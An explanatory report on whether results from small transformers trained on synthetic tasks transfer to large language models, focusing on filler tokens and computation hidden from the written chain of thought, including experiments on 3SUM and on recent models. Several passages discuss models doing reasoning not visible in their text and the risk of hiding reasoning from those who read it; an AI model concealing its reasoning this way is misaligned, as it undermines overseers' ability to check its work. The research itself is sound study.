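# How well findings on synthetic algorithmic tasks transfer to reasoning in large models

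## What are synthetic tasks for, and what would it mean for a finding to transfer?

A synthetic algorithmic task is an artificial problem generated by a rule, with a known correct algorithm and a difficulty that the experimenter can adjust. Examples include adding hours on a clock face and deciding whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers train small neural networks on such tasks, often with only about a million parameters (adjustable numbers), and then draw conclusions about reasoning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Large language models have many thousands of times more parameters and learned from an enormous body of text rather than a single task, so it is an open question each time whether a finding about the small network also holds for the large one.

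### How a transformer produces a token

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At each position in the sequence, the network starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for the token there, and passes that vector through a stack of layers.

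A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention compares the vector at one position with the vectors at earlier positions and copies in information, mostly from those that match best. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so each position holds a running total of the layers' outputs, which researchers call the residual stream. The system turns the top layer's vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks one. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one token.

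A model has a fixed number of layers, and layer 10 can use only what layers 1 to 9 have computed, at its own position or earlier ones. This limits the computation's serial depth, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another before the next token appears. A single pass through a model with L layers provides about L layers' worth of serial depth. A longer prompt adds positions, which allows more work in parallel but does not increase serial depth.

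A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results. After each pass, the system appends the new token to the sequence and runs the network again, so a result from the top layer becomes input to the bottom one. Suppose a model has to work out 3 × 4 + 5 and first writes "12". On the next pass, even the lowest layers can use the 12, and every layer is available for the addition. A model with L layers that writes m tokens before its answer has roughly m × L layers to use in sequence. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought (CoT). With a long enough CoT, a transformer can in theory carry out any computation, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, which compares seven theories of what transformers can do.

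Researchers test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning by making it answer immediately, which is called no-CoT answering. Hidden computation is any work towards the answer that happens in the network's internal states and doesn't appear in its text. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, are an intermediate case. They contain no information about the problem, but each one adds a position at which the layers can work.

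### Four tasks

Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. The string 1 0 1 1 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Flipping any single bit changes the answer, so a network that ignores even one position cannot do better than chance on random strings.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. All the possible sums fit in a finite table (12 × 12 = 144 entries for a twelve-hour clock), so an experimenter can train a network on some entries and test it on the rest.

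3SUM asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list 4, −1, 7, −3, 9 the answer is yes, because 4 − 1 − 3 = 0. A list of n numbers contains n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so this list has 10 and a list of twenty has 1,140. But the checks don't depend on each other, so they can all run in parallel. This made 3SUM a natural choice for an experiment on filler tokens.

Multi-hop lookup is a chain of lookups, called hops, in which the result of each hop is the input to the next. If Ann reports to Ben, Ben reports to Cleo, and Cleo reports to Dev, then it takes three hops to find that the boss of Ann's boss's boss is Dev. The straightforward method has to take the hops in order, because it can't look up Ben's boss before finding that Ann's boss is Ben. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a study of how to compare network designs, uses a version with up to 375 items linked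 in a scrambled order and asks for the item k steps along from a given one. Allen-Zhu also observes that a chain of thought removes most of the difficulty, because writing each intermediate name turns a k-hop problem into k separate one-hop problems.

### The case for toy problems, and the case against

Researchers give language models synthetic tasks, such as adding hours on a clock, because they can control them, not because they need the answers. They know the correct algorithm, so a program can mark every answer, and anyone who examines the inside of the network has some idea of what to look for. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by changing the number of bits, the length of a list or the number of hops.

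The researcher can also rule out memorised answers, which is very hard to do with a commercial model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give this as a reason for training from scratch. Test questions leak into the training data of large models, and natural data mix so many factors that an experimenter cannot vary just one. Generating the data avoids both problems. There are over a trillion 40-bit strings, for example, so training rarely has to repeat one.

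Experiments on synthetic tasks also need little computing power, so researchers can repeat them many times. Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, completed more than 1,700 training runs in little more than a day on one machine with several graphics processors. A frontier model takes weeks on dozens of such machines, and nobody trains it ten times to check whether a result was luck. At the scale that university groups can afford, which Allen-Zhu puts at about 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, changing only the random starting point or the order of the data can move a test score by 2 to 4%, which is at least as large as many of the improvements reported for new designs.

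In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, an essay defending such models, Liu (2026) fairly states a common complaint about them. What works in a toy model may not work in the real thing, and if it does, it may work for entirely different reasons. The second problem is more troublesome because a researcher can notice that a large model fails where the small one succeeded, but it is much harder to notice that both succeed by unrelated means.

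### What transfer is

A finding transfers if it holds in a setting other than the original one. Researchers in other sciences call this external validity. Here the original setting is a small model on a synthetic task, and the new setting is a large model on natural problems, such as homework questions or bugs in programs.

Moving from a toy setting to a real one changes both the network and the data. Liu insists on distinguishing the two, because either can be simple or complex independently of the other. If a finding fails to transfer, the failure alone does not show which change was responsible. Liu therefore proposes changing one feature at a time, for example by training a large network on the toy data or by simplifying the natural data until the behaviour changes. An easy version is to give the puzzle to a large language model in a prompt, which changes the network and its training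 history but keeps the problem. A finding that holds there has transferred part of the way, but whether it matters for the homework question is still open.

### Five kinds of claim

How much the small setting must have in common with the large one depends on the claim. A small experiment can support a claim about what is possible, what is impossible, how a network computes something, how it learns to do so, or which of two designs is better. People often fail to distinguish these kinds of claim, which causes much of the disagreement about toy tasks.

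A **possibility claim** needs the least evidence. A single small transformer that follows three hops without writing out intermediate steps disproves the claim that no transformer can, however artificial its training. Philosophers of science call this a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about, as opposed to a how-actually explanation, which identifies the mechanism that produces it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) use the distinction in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* to ask what language models can teach us about human language, and they borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling put two kinds of counter on a grid and let each one move if too few of its neighbours (fewer than a third, for instance) were of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate blocks. The grid did not resemble any actual city and was not meant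 to, but the result undermined the belief that segregation must come from strong prejudice.

For a claim that transformers can do something to transfer, the two settings need to share little more than the architecture, with the larger network at least as deep and wide as the smaller one. Concluding that a particular language model *does* it requires far more. The training data must have rewarded the skill, and the problem must have the same structure in both settings. For example, reasoning over facts in the prompt is a different problem from reasoning over facts the model has to recall from its weights. Some claims about what transformers can do don't involve training at all. Altabaa and colleagues point out that theoretical predictions that a task is easy tend to rest on handcrafted solutions, which training may not find.

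An **impossibility claim** can come from a proof or from failed attempts to train a network on the task. A proof covers every network that meets its assumptions, so it applies to a large model only if that model has the same kind of attention and numerical precision and answers in a single forward pass, without writing intermediate steps. The best-known proofs, which tie a forward pass to a class of shallow circuits called TC0, also assume that one network of fixed size must handle inputs of every length. When input length is limited, as Altabaa and colleagues note, a large enough model may store the answers in a lookup table. The table for 20-bit parity has about a million entries, which is few for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

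A failed training run is weaker evidence than a proof. It shows that training failed with a particular number of layers, amount of data and amount of feedback, and all of these have to match before the failure is strong evidence about a larger model. A proof that no solution exists for an idealised network can also correctly predict that a real model will fail without explaining why, because the real model may have a solution that training never reaches.

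Possibility and impossibility claims also go wrong in different ways. Suppose a small transformer learns to answer questions like the one about the chain from Ann to Dev without writing anything, and a large language model then gets them wrong. The result from the small transformer still shows that transformers can do it, but it is irrelevant to the large model, which did not learn to. Now suppose researchers train a hundred small transformers on chains of twenty hops, all of them fail, and the researchers conclude that no transformer can follow twenty hops without writing. A single large model that reliably does so would refute that conclusion, even though the observations behind it were sound. A failure by the large model would not prove the conclusion, since the model might have failed for lack of training.

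A **mechanism claim** is about how a network computes something, so correct answers alone can't establish it. Two networks can both give 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock, even if one stores all 144 sums and the other turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For the mechanism to carry over, the problem must have the same structure in both settings, including how numbers are represented as tokens. Ordinary addition involves carrying and doesn't wrap around, so a method that works on a clock might be of little use for it. The training must also be comparable, because a small network can devote all its weights to one task, while a language model has to use its weights for many. In Suzuki and Sugawara's terms, the step to the large model turns a how-possibly explanation into a how-actually one, which requires examining the large model's internals.

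For a **learning claim** to transfer, the training regimes have to match. One much-studied example is grokking, where a network generalises long after it has memorised its training examples. In the classic setting, a small network trains on the same few examples thousands of times, whereas language models train on most of their text once or a few times. The number of repetitions, the ratio of data to parameters, the mix of tasks and gaps in difficulty could each affect whether a finding transfers. Allen-Zhu warns that a model trained on one-hop and three-hop problems, but no two-hop ones, may learn the three-hop problems late and unpredictably.

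Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about simplified settings, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. But their claims for these settings are fairly modest: solvable cases reveal phenomena and mechanisms to look for in realistic networks, and each of the more lifelike toy models captures only part of how such networks learn. On this view, a small experiment about learning supplies a hypothesis that still has to be tested at scale.

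A **design claim** transfers if the ranking of designs holds in large models, even if the scores do not. The ranking is useful only if the task measures something that limits large models in use and is hard enough to tell the designs apart. Allen-Zhu, who advocates choosing architectures by synthetic tasks, therefore restricts which tasks count and excludes shallow ones such as copying and simple recall. The model must do the work internally, because a chain of thought would mask differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu gives little weight to performance on inputs longer than those in training, because it varies too much from one run to the next. The skill must also matter in the real world, which excludes adding ten-digit numbers, since a calculator can do that.

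*CoPE* (2026), a paper on how models encode word positions in long texts, supports the ban on shallow tasks by arguing against synthetic recall tests. On several of these tests, every method scores close to perfect at lengths where real tasks still show large gaps between methods. This is a good reason to distrust those tests, but not obviously a reason to distrust harder ones. Model size is a problem for all synthetic tests, because a design that wins at a million parameters may lose at a hundred billion. The ranking of designs therefore has to hold at several sizes before anyone extends it to an untried size.

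## What did the 3SUM experiment show about hidden computation?

A chain of thought might help a model because the intermediate results are useful, as when a written "12" makes the next addition easy, or because the extra tokens give the network more positions to compute on. If extra positions are enough, the text before an answer may be unrelated to how the model reached it, which would make reading a model's reasoning a less reliable way to check it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) separated the two explanations in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the reasoning with a row of dots. Their small transformers learned to solve a version of 3SUM with the dots but not without them.

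### The task

In this version of 3SUM, each item in the list is a short row of digits. Adding items means adding each column separately and keeping only the last digit of the sum, without carrying. For example, 73 + 27 = 90, because 7 + 2 is 9 and 3 + 7 is 10, which leaves 0. The network has to decide whether any three different items add up to zero in every column.

Pfau and colleagues illustrate the task with the list 01, 10, 73, 27. The four items make six pairs, and for each pair exactly one item would bring the total to 00.

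| Pair | Sum | Item needed to reach 00 | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 + 10 | 11 | 99 | no |
| 01 + 73 | 74 | 36 | no |
| 01 + 27 | 28 | 82 | no |
| 10 + 73 | 83 | 27 | yes |
| 10 + 27 | 37 | 73 | yes |
| 73 + 27 | 90 | 10 | yes |

The answer is yes, since the last three items add up to zero modulo 10 in both columns (1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10). The table has three matches because the triple contains three pairs, and the remaining item brings each pair's sum to zero.

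Starting from pairs saves work because a list of twelve items has 220 triples but only 66 pairs. After summing a pair, the algorithm only has to search the list for the one item that would complete the triple.

### How dots can do the work

Suppose six dots follow the list. In one layer, the network can use attention to copy two items to each dot's position and add them. The position alone determines which pair a dot gets (01 and 10 for the first dot, 01 and 73 for the second, and so on), so the network can compute all six sums in parallel. The vector at the fourth dot represents 83, the sum of 10 and 73.

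In the next layer, each dot position attends to the whole list again to find an item that cancels its sum. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) showed how a single attention unit can run this search. The unit can treat each digit as an angle, like an hour on a ten-hour clock, and score two items by adding their angles in each column and taking the cosine. The cosine is highest when the angles add up to zero or a full turn, which happens exactly when the digits add up to 0 or 10. For 83, the item 27 gets the top score in both columns. If the network multiplies the scores by a large constant, nearly all the attention goes to that item, and the fourth dot ends up with a total of 00.

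The answer position then attends to all the dots and produces "True" if any of them holds 00. A longer list needs more dots, but the procedure takes about three layers for a list of any length.

### What the networks learned

Pfau and colleagues trained a scaled-down version of Meta's openly available Llama model, with 34 million parameters and 4 layers, from random weights on 10 million examples. Half the examples had dots between the list and the answer, and half had a written chain of thought that went through the pair sums in a fixed order. All the test examples used dots. For comparison, they trained the same design to answer immediately, with 25 passes through the data instead of 5.

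With six three-digit items, the networks solved the task with or without dots. A gap opened as the lists grew. At twelve items, the network with dots still got 100% right, while the one without got 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. The data format does not explain this gap, because the network without dots solved the task at six items. Adding digits to each item also opened a gap, which appeared at three digits with ten items but not until six digits with eight items.

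The input was easier to process than ordinary text. The network received each item as a ready-made vector that included its position in the list, whereas a language model has to assemble numbers from tokens. Pfau and colleagues chose this format to save computing power.

Differences in training might also explain the gap at twelve items, because half of the training examples for the network with dots contained written pair sums, while the other network's examples contained none. A second task, 2SUM-Transform, helps address this objection. The network has to count the pairs that add up to zero, which a transformer can do in a single forward pass. To make the task harder, Pfau and colleagues shifted all the digits by amounts that depend on a key, and put the key at the end of the list. Each position has access only to earlier tokens, so only positions after the key can undo the shift.

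The filler in this task was the scrambled list repeated with dots in between. In the best of five runs, networks scored 95.1% when they wrote out the unscrambled items, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither, so filler gave about nine tenths of the benefit of a chain of thought. The 78.7% is less impressive than it looks, since always giving the most common answer scores 63% and the networks reached 75% within their first pass through the data. Pfau and colleagues also tried adding written chains of thought to the training of the network without filler, but it did worse, so better training does not explain the gap between filler and no filler, at least on this task.

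### What the dot positions contain

A network could do well with dots without storing anything useful at them, so Pfau and colleagues tested the dot positions directly. They took a network that had learned to handle fourteen items with 184 dots, froze everything except the last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with each increase in dots and reached 98% with 60% of the dots. This fits the pair-sum procedure fairly well, because fourteen items make 91 pairs, about half of 184. If each dot handles one pair, the later dots should add little.

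To check whether the retrained layer could be solving the problem by itself, Pfau and colleagues repeated the test on a network trained with ten one-digit items, a task that needs no dots. The retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried, so the test did not show a benefit from additional dots on a task that doesn't need them.

This is good evidence that the answer depends on something in the vectors at the dots, but it doesn't show what. To find out, Bharadwaj (2024), in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained the same design on lists of seven items and converted the vectors at each layer into the tokens they most resembled. In the first two layers, the dot positions mostly gave digits from the chain of thought. The dot itself began to replace these digits in the third layer, and by the fourth it ranked first,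 often with a digit from the chain of thought second.

This evidence doesn't establish that the network does its sums early and hides them at the end. Seven items is barely more than the six that a network can handle without dots. Half of the training examples also contained written reasoning, so the digits could be left over from learning to predict that text and play no role in producing the answer. Bharadwaj also recovered whole chains of thought by choosing the second-ranked token whenever the dot ranked first, but this procedure feeds the digits back into the network, so it is no longer working over dots.

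### Why filler widens a computation but cannot lengthen it

The 3SUM question has the form "there is an i, there is a j and there is a k such that items i, j and k add up to zero", which nests three quantifiers (phrases such as "there is" and "for every"). With n items, each quantifier has n candidates, so trying every combination takes about n³ checks. A layer of attention compares every position with every other, which gives only about n² comparisons. Filler dots make up for this shortfall by adding positions. For a sentence with k nested quantifiers, n^k dots provide one position for every combination, and the network can check them all at once.

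Sanford and colleagues proved part of the intuition behind this. They showed that a single layer of ordinary attention can match triples in long lists only if the product of three quantities grows almost in proportion to the list's length: the number of attention heads (units that run side by side in a layer), the size of the vectors and the numerical precision. Ordinary attention has this difficulty because it compares items two at a time. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) gives a modified attention mechanism that scores three items together and needs only two heads for the task.

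But for networks with several layers, the limit is only a conjecture. Pfau and colleagues mention that the estimate from Sanford and colleagues would allow a transformer with 10 million parameters to handle lists of up to 10,000 items, but they dismiss that estimate as unrealistically loose. They may well be right, but then no theorem explains why a network with 34 million parameters fails at twelve items. The 66% is the result of a failed training run, and a different training method might succeed without dots.

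Dots give a model more positions to compute over but, unlike a chain of thought, they don't increase the number of steps it can compute in sequence. A thousand dots in a 4-layer network still go through only four layers. The essay *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler to making a model's layers bigger, and a chain of thought to adding layers.

Width can sometimes substitute for length, as the essay also acknowledges. If a step depends on a result that isn't available yet, a network can work through every possible result in parallel and discard the wrong ones. 2SUM-Transform has only ten possible keys, so a wide enough network could count the pairs under all ten and pick one count when the key arrives. But the number of branches multiplies with each step, so five steps in a row with ten possibilities each would need 100,000 branches.

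### What later theory established

Pfau and colleagues showed that a transformer with filler stays within TC0, the class of problems that limits a single forward pass, as long as the number of filler tokens grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. They could not show that filler lets a transformer solve everything in that class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it does, for a slightly idealised form of attention. ("Padding" here means blank filler tokens.)

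The proof turns the counting argument about quantifiers into a construction. Each padding position represents one choice of values for all the variables in a logical formula, and each layer evaluates the next larger part of the formula. To check whether some value of i satisfies a part of the formula, a position attends to all the positions that differ from it only in the value of i, averages their results, and checks whether the average is above zero. For a list of twelve items and three variables, this takes 12³ = 1,728 positions. The pair-sum method needs only 66 because it uses attention to find the third item.

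None of this shows that a transformer can solve fewer problems without filler. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) gave the first proof that it can solve fewer, for networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits. ("Pause tokens" are filler.) Such a network without filler can do no more than a shallow circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of the input length, and some problems need larger shallow circuits. With filler, the network can solve those problems too, because each extra token can stand for a gate or a wire.

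Theorists more often assume that precision grows slowly with the length of the input. Under that assumption, London and Kanade found, as Merrill and Sabharwal did, that filler lets a transformer solve every problem in TC0. They could not prove that a transformer without filler is unable to do the same. A proof would probably need progress on how large certain circuits must be, which is a long-standing open problem. So the belief that filler adds power in this setting still rests on experiments and the n² argument.

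These theorems depend on only some of their idealisations. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) varied the type of attention and the width of the network and found that, with enough padding, neither changes which problems a transformer can solve, although precision and depth do.

### Why the networks found filler hard to learn

Training may never find the solutions that these theorems prove exist, and Pfau and colleagues encountered this problem twice. First, they trained networks only on examples with dots in place of written chains of thought. On lists of fourteen three-digit items, accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than answering immediately. The likely reason is a lack of feedback. When the correct next token is always a dot, the network gets no signal about which sum its internal vector should represent, and only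 the final "True" or "False" is informative. A written list of pair sums supplies a target for every position.

They then tried a different kind of written reasoning, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Take the list 15, 75, 22, 13. The chain of thought adds up the first column of each triple and continues to the second column only if the first sum is zero modulo 10. For 15, 75 and 22, the first column passes with 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, but the second gives 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, which leaves 2. For 75, 22 and 13, both columns add up to 10, so the answer is yes. The other two triples fail on the first column and never appear in the text.

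People tend to reason this way, skipping whatever they have already ruled out, but the triple checked at a given place in the chain then depends on the results of earlier checks. A dot at that place has no fixed computation assigned to it, so the network can't divide the work among the dots in advance. When Pfau and colleagues mixed these chains of thought with dot examples in training, accuracy with dots stayed at the level of immediate answering in 8 of 9 runs. The exception, on a list of ten items, still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it hardly used them. Bharadwaj's network was also trained on reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier ones, which is another reason to doubt that it needed its dots.

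London and Kanade had similar trouble when they trained two-layer transformers to compute parity. No network beat chance when trained on only the final answer. They then gave each pause token its own target: the target for the first was whether the string contained at least one 1, for the second whether it contained at least two, and so on. For the string 1011, the targets are 1, 1, 1, 0, and alternately adding and subtracting them gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the parity is odd. With these targets, networks with pause tokens did better than the alternatives on long strings, while a network without them fell to chance by 100 bits. The comparison is not quite even, because only the last position in the network without pause tokens has access to the whole string, so that network had to learn from a different hint, the parity of the bits so far.

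Gradual teaching can also work, at least in theory. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, studied networks that must find the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits. If the subset has eight bits, the written solution combines them into four results, then two, then one. Training begins with all of these steps visible, then replaces the first four results with blanks, then the next two, until the network produces the answer in a single pass. Huang and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer learns the task this way from a manageable number of examples. The proof needs a specially designed attention pattern, and the method relies on the steps at each level being independent of one another, much like the pair sums in 3SUM.

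### What the paper predicted about large models

Pfau and colleagues thought that the large language models of early 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler. On common question-answering and mathematics tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had done no better with filler than without it. But Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming the same of larger models. The 3SUM result had shown that the architecture was not the obstacle, so the failures could have come from the training data or from test questions that filler could not help with.

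They also expected that learning to use filler would require parallelisable supervision, meaning examples whose steps don't depend on one another. They predicted that existing models would benefit from filler if trained on such examples. For models trained on ordinary text, they expected the ability to emerge if the text contained enough problems that split into parallel parts and demonstrations of how to split them. London and Kanade were sceptical about the demonstrations, because most written reasoning is sequential, and concluded that the risk of models hiding their reasoning in filler was limited. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* also considers it unlikely that a model would pick up a general method by accident during reinforcement learning. If a model gained from filler without special training, that would be evidence that ordinary training supplies more of the right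 supervision than these predictions assumed.

Pfau and colleagues' most specific prediction was that filler would be unlikely to help large models with integer addition. With lists of eight items, even a 34-million-parameter network needed at least six digits per item before dots made a difference, and they reasoned that addition lacks the rich structure needed for dots to help a much larger model. They suggested looking at natural-language tasks instead. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) have since tested large models on a task that combines the two, recalling facts and adding them, and found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler helped.

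## Do large language models compute over meaningless tokens?

Many large language models released since 2024 answer some questions more accurately when filler, such as a row of dots or numbers, is placed between the question and the answer. As far as researchers can tell, nobody trained the models to use this filler. In two of these models, researchers have also found parts of the calculation at the filler positions. The earliest tests suggested that filler did not help models.

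### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chain of thought helps only because it lets a model do more computation. They replaced the reasoning with ellipses. For each question, they collected 100 chains of thought and tried filler lengths up to that of the longest chain, in steps of five tokens. They found that the filler produced no gain in accuracy.

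Pfau and colleagues cite a second set of tests, run by Kshitij Sachan in 2023, in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler either. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 often got the filler itself wrong, for instance by skipping numbers while counting to 20. GPT-4 did gain on one of four mathematics tasks, though nobody knew why. Filler raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by about ten points, and a second prompt gave a similar result.

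A model might fail to use filler because its training text contained none. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by inserting a special pause token at random places in the text used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and a pause lands before "sat". The model isn't trained to predict the pause itself, but it has to predict "sat" from the pause position, one position later than usual, so training rewards any useful computation at the pause.

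According to a summary by Brauer and colleagues, models pretrained with pauses did better on a range of tests, while adding pauses only in fine-tuning (a shorter, later round of training) gave mixed results. In early 2024 it was therefore reasonable to think that a model needed a lot of special training before filler could help it.

### Gains without special training

Brauer and colleagues credit Ryan Greenblatt with overturning this view. In December 2025, Greenblatt had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 immediately answer 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from an American contest for middle-school pupils. The best-known mathematics benchmarks were unsuitable because Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% of their problems right without reasoning, and its success did not depend on their difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

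On the 907 problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% with nothing before the answer and 51% when the prompt first counted from 1 to 300. Because both scores come from the same problems, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The model scored 50% with ellipses as filler and 51% with the pseudo-Latin placeholder text "lorem ipsum". Accuracy rose fairly smoothly with the amount of filler, though it often fell again when the filler was very long.

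Repeating the problem five times also brought Opus 4.5 to 51%. Pfau and colleagues count a repeated question as filler, since it adds no information and takes hardly any computation to produce. Repetition may still have an advantage over dots, because every position in a second copy of the problem has access to the whole problem, including a question at the end that the early positions in the first copy can't access. In weaker models, repetition generally helped more than counting did. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is the earliest model with a measurable gain from repetition.

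The prompt told Opus 4.5 that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem, and this hint alone might have improved its answers. But changing the wording made almost no difference as long as the filler was there. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) later removed the hint in a multiplication test. Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% with filler and the hint, 80.8% with filler alone, and 71.8% without filler.

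The apparent size of the gain depends on how it is measured. One measure is the no-CoT time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model gets right half the time when it must answer immediately. On the competition problems, repetition lengthened this horizon by a factor of about 1.3 in every model that could use it, and the ability to use it appeared rather suddenly as models became more capable. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the factor is rough.

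The experiments in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) complicate the idea that the ability to benefit from filler tokens comes with scale. The models also improved with filler without being trained to use it, but the smaller ones improved more, perhaps because they have less capacity. The two findings are compatible if filler makes up for limited capacity only on problems that a model can already solve some of the time.

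OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gained twice as much from filler as Opus 4.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports a September 2026 filler test on 897 competition problems, apparently Greenblatt's collection minus ten used as worked examples. Astra scored 77% without filler. Ten counting tokens added 2.1 points, 50 added 6.5, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added 12.4, while 1,000 did no better than 500. With 500 tokens, Astra made fewer than half as many mistakes as it did without filler. It produced no hidden reasoning tokens in any of its 71,000 answers, so a concealed chain of thought does not explain the gain.

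Astra gained much less on other tests. With 500 filler tokens, its score rose by nearly 4 points on graduate-level science questions and by about the same amount on computing hashes (short codes that a fixed procedure derives from a text). Astra already scored 99% or more on three tests, so it had almost no room to improve on them. On a numerical test of strategic scheming, Astra's score fell by 14 points with ten filler tokens. That test has only 106 questions, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise, and it shrank with longer filler.

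### Which models, and which filler?

Baherwani and colleagues compared 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations, such as ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100 in order.

A model that is supposed to answer immediately may write out some reasoning first. The surest way to prevent this is prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's reply. Here the prefilled text is the filler followed by "Answer:", so the model only has to write the number. Ten of the 13 models supported prefilling.

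| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Four-digit multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% → 16.0% | 99.3% → 99.2% |
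| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4% → 12.6% | 31.5% → 35.8% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

On nested arithmetic, the Claude and Gemini models gained about ten points, but the seven models with public weights showed no clear gain. More models improved on multiplication. Most of the models that didn't improve on nested arithmetic solved few of the problems without filler, which again suggests that filler helps with problems near the limit of a model's ability.

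The figures for the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, are harder to interpret because these models do not allow prefilling. Opus 4.6 appears to jump from 62% to 92% on nested arithmetic, but when the prompt asked it to write the counting filler itself, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its replies. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those replies. Models are more likely to reason openly about hard problems, so the remaining problems were probably easier. Opus 4.5 scored 67% when it could reason and the researchers discarded the replies in which it did, but only 57 to 58% when prefilling prevented it from reasoning. This difference suggests that the bias is about as large as the real effect of filler.

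The kind of filler matters more in some models than in others. Opus 4.5 improved with almost all of the 17 kinds that Baherwani and colleagues tried, including Fibonacci numbers and animal names. Random numbers and the digits of pi made Qwen3-235B worse at multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples, but better when it contained ten. A self-hosted Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication, but close to zero after a list of animals or fruits, because it produced long, rambling output instead of a short answer. Filler can therefore change how a model behaves as well as how much it can compute, and researchers who test only one kind of filler may mistake one effect for the other.

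Filler seems to help whether the model writes it or is given it. Opus 4.5 did slightly better on multiplication when it produced the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in text, to write filler instead of reasoning, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

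### Looking for the calculation

Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at the filler positions, which a gain in accuracy does not show. They used two models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion), and chose four tasks in which the correct intermediate results are known.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
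| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter of a looked-up name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | See below | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

In the equations task, the prompt defines several variables with nonsense names, and some of the variables are irrelevant to the answer. One prompt sets bec to 50 and cad to 2 × bec − 21, then asks for 2 × cad − 29. The intermediate values are 50, 100, 79 and 158, and the answer is 129. Unlike the other three tasks, this one requires no knowledge of the world. Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version because the original left it too little room for improvement.

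Dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well as filler on one-fact addition, but scrambling the order of the numbers or letters lowered scores by about ten points. Filler before the question did not help, because those positions have no access to the question. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar result in Opus 4.5 on multiplication, where filler added 8.9 points after the question but only 1.6 before it.

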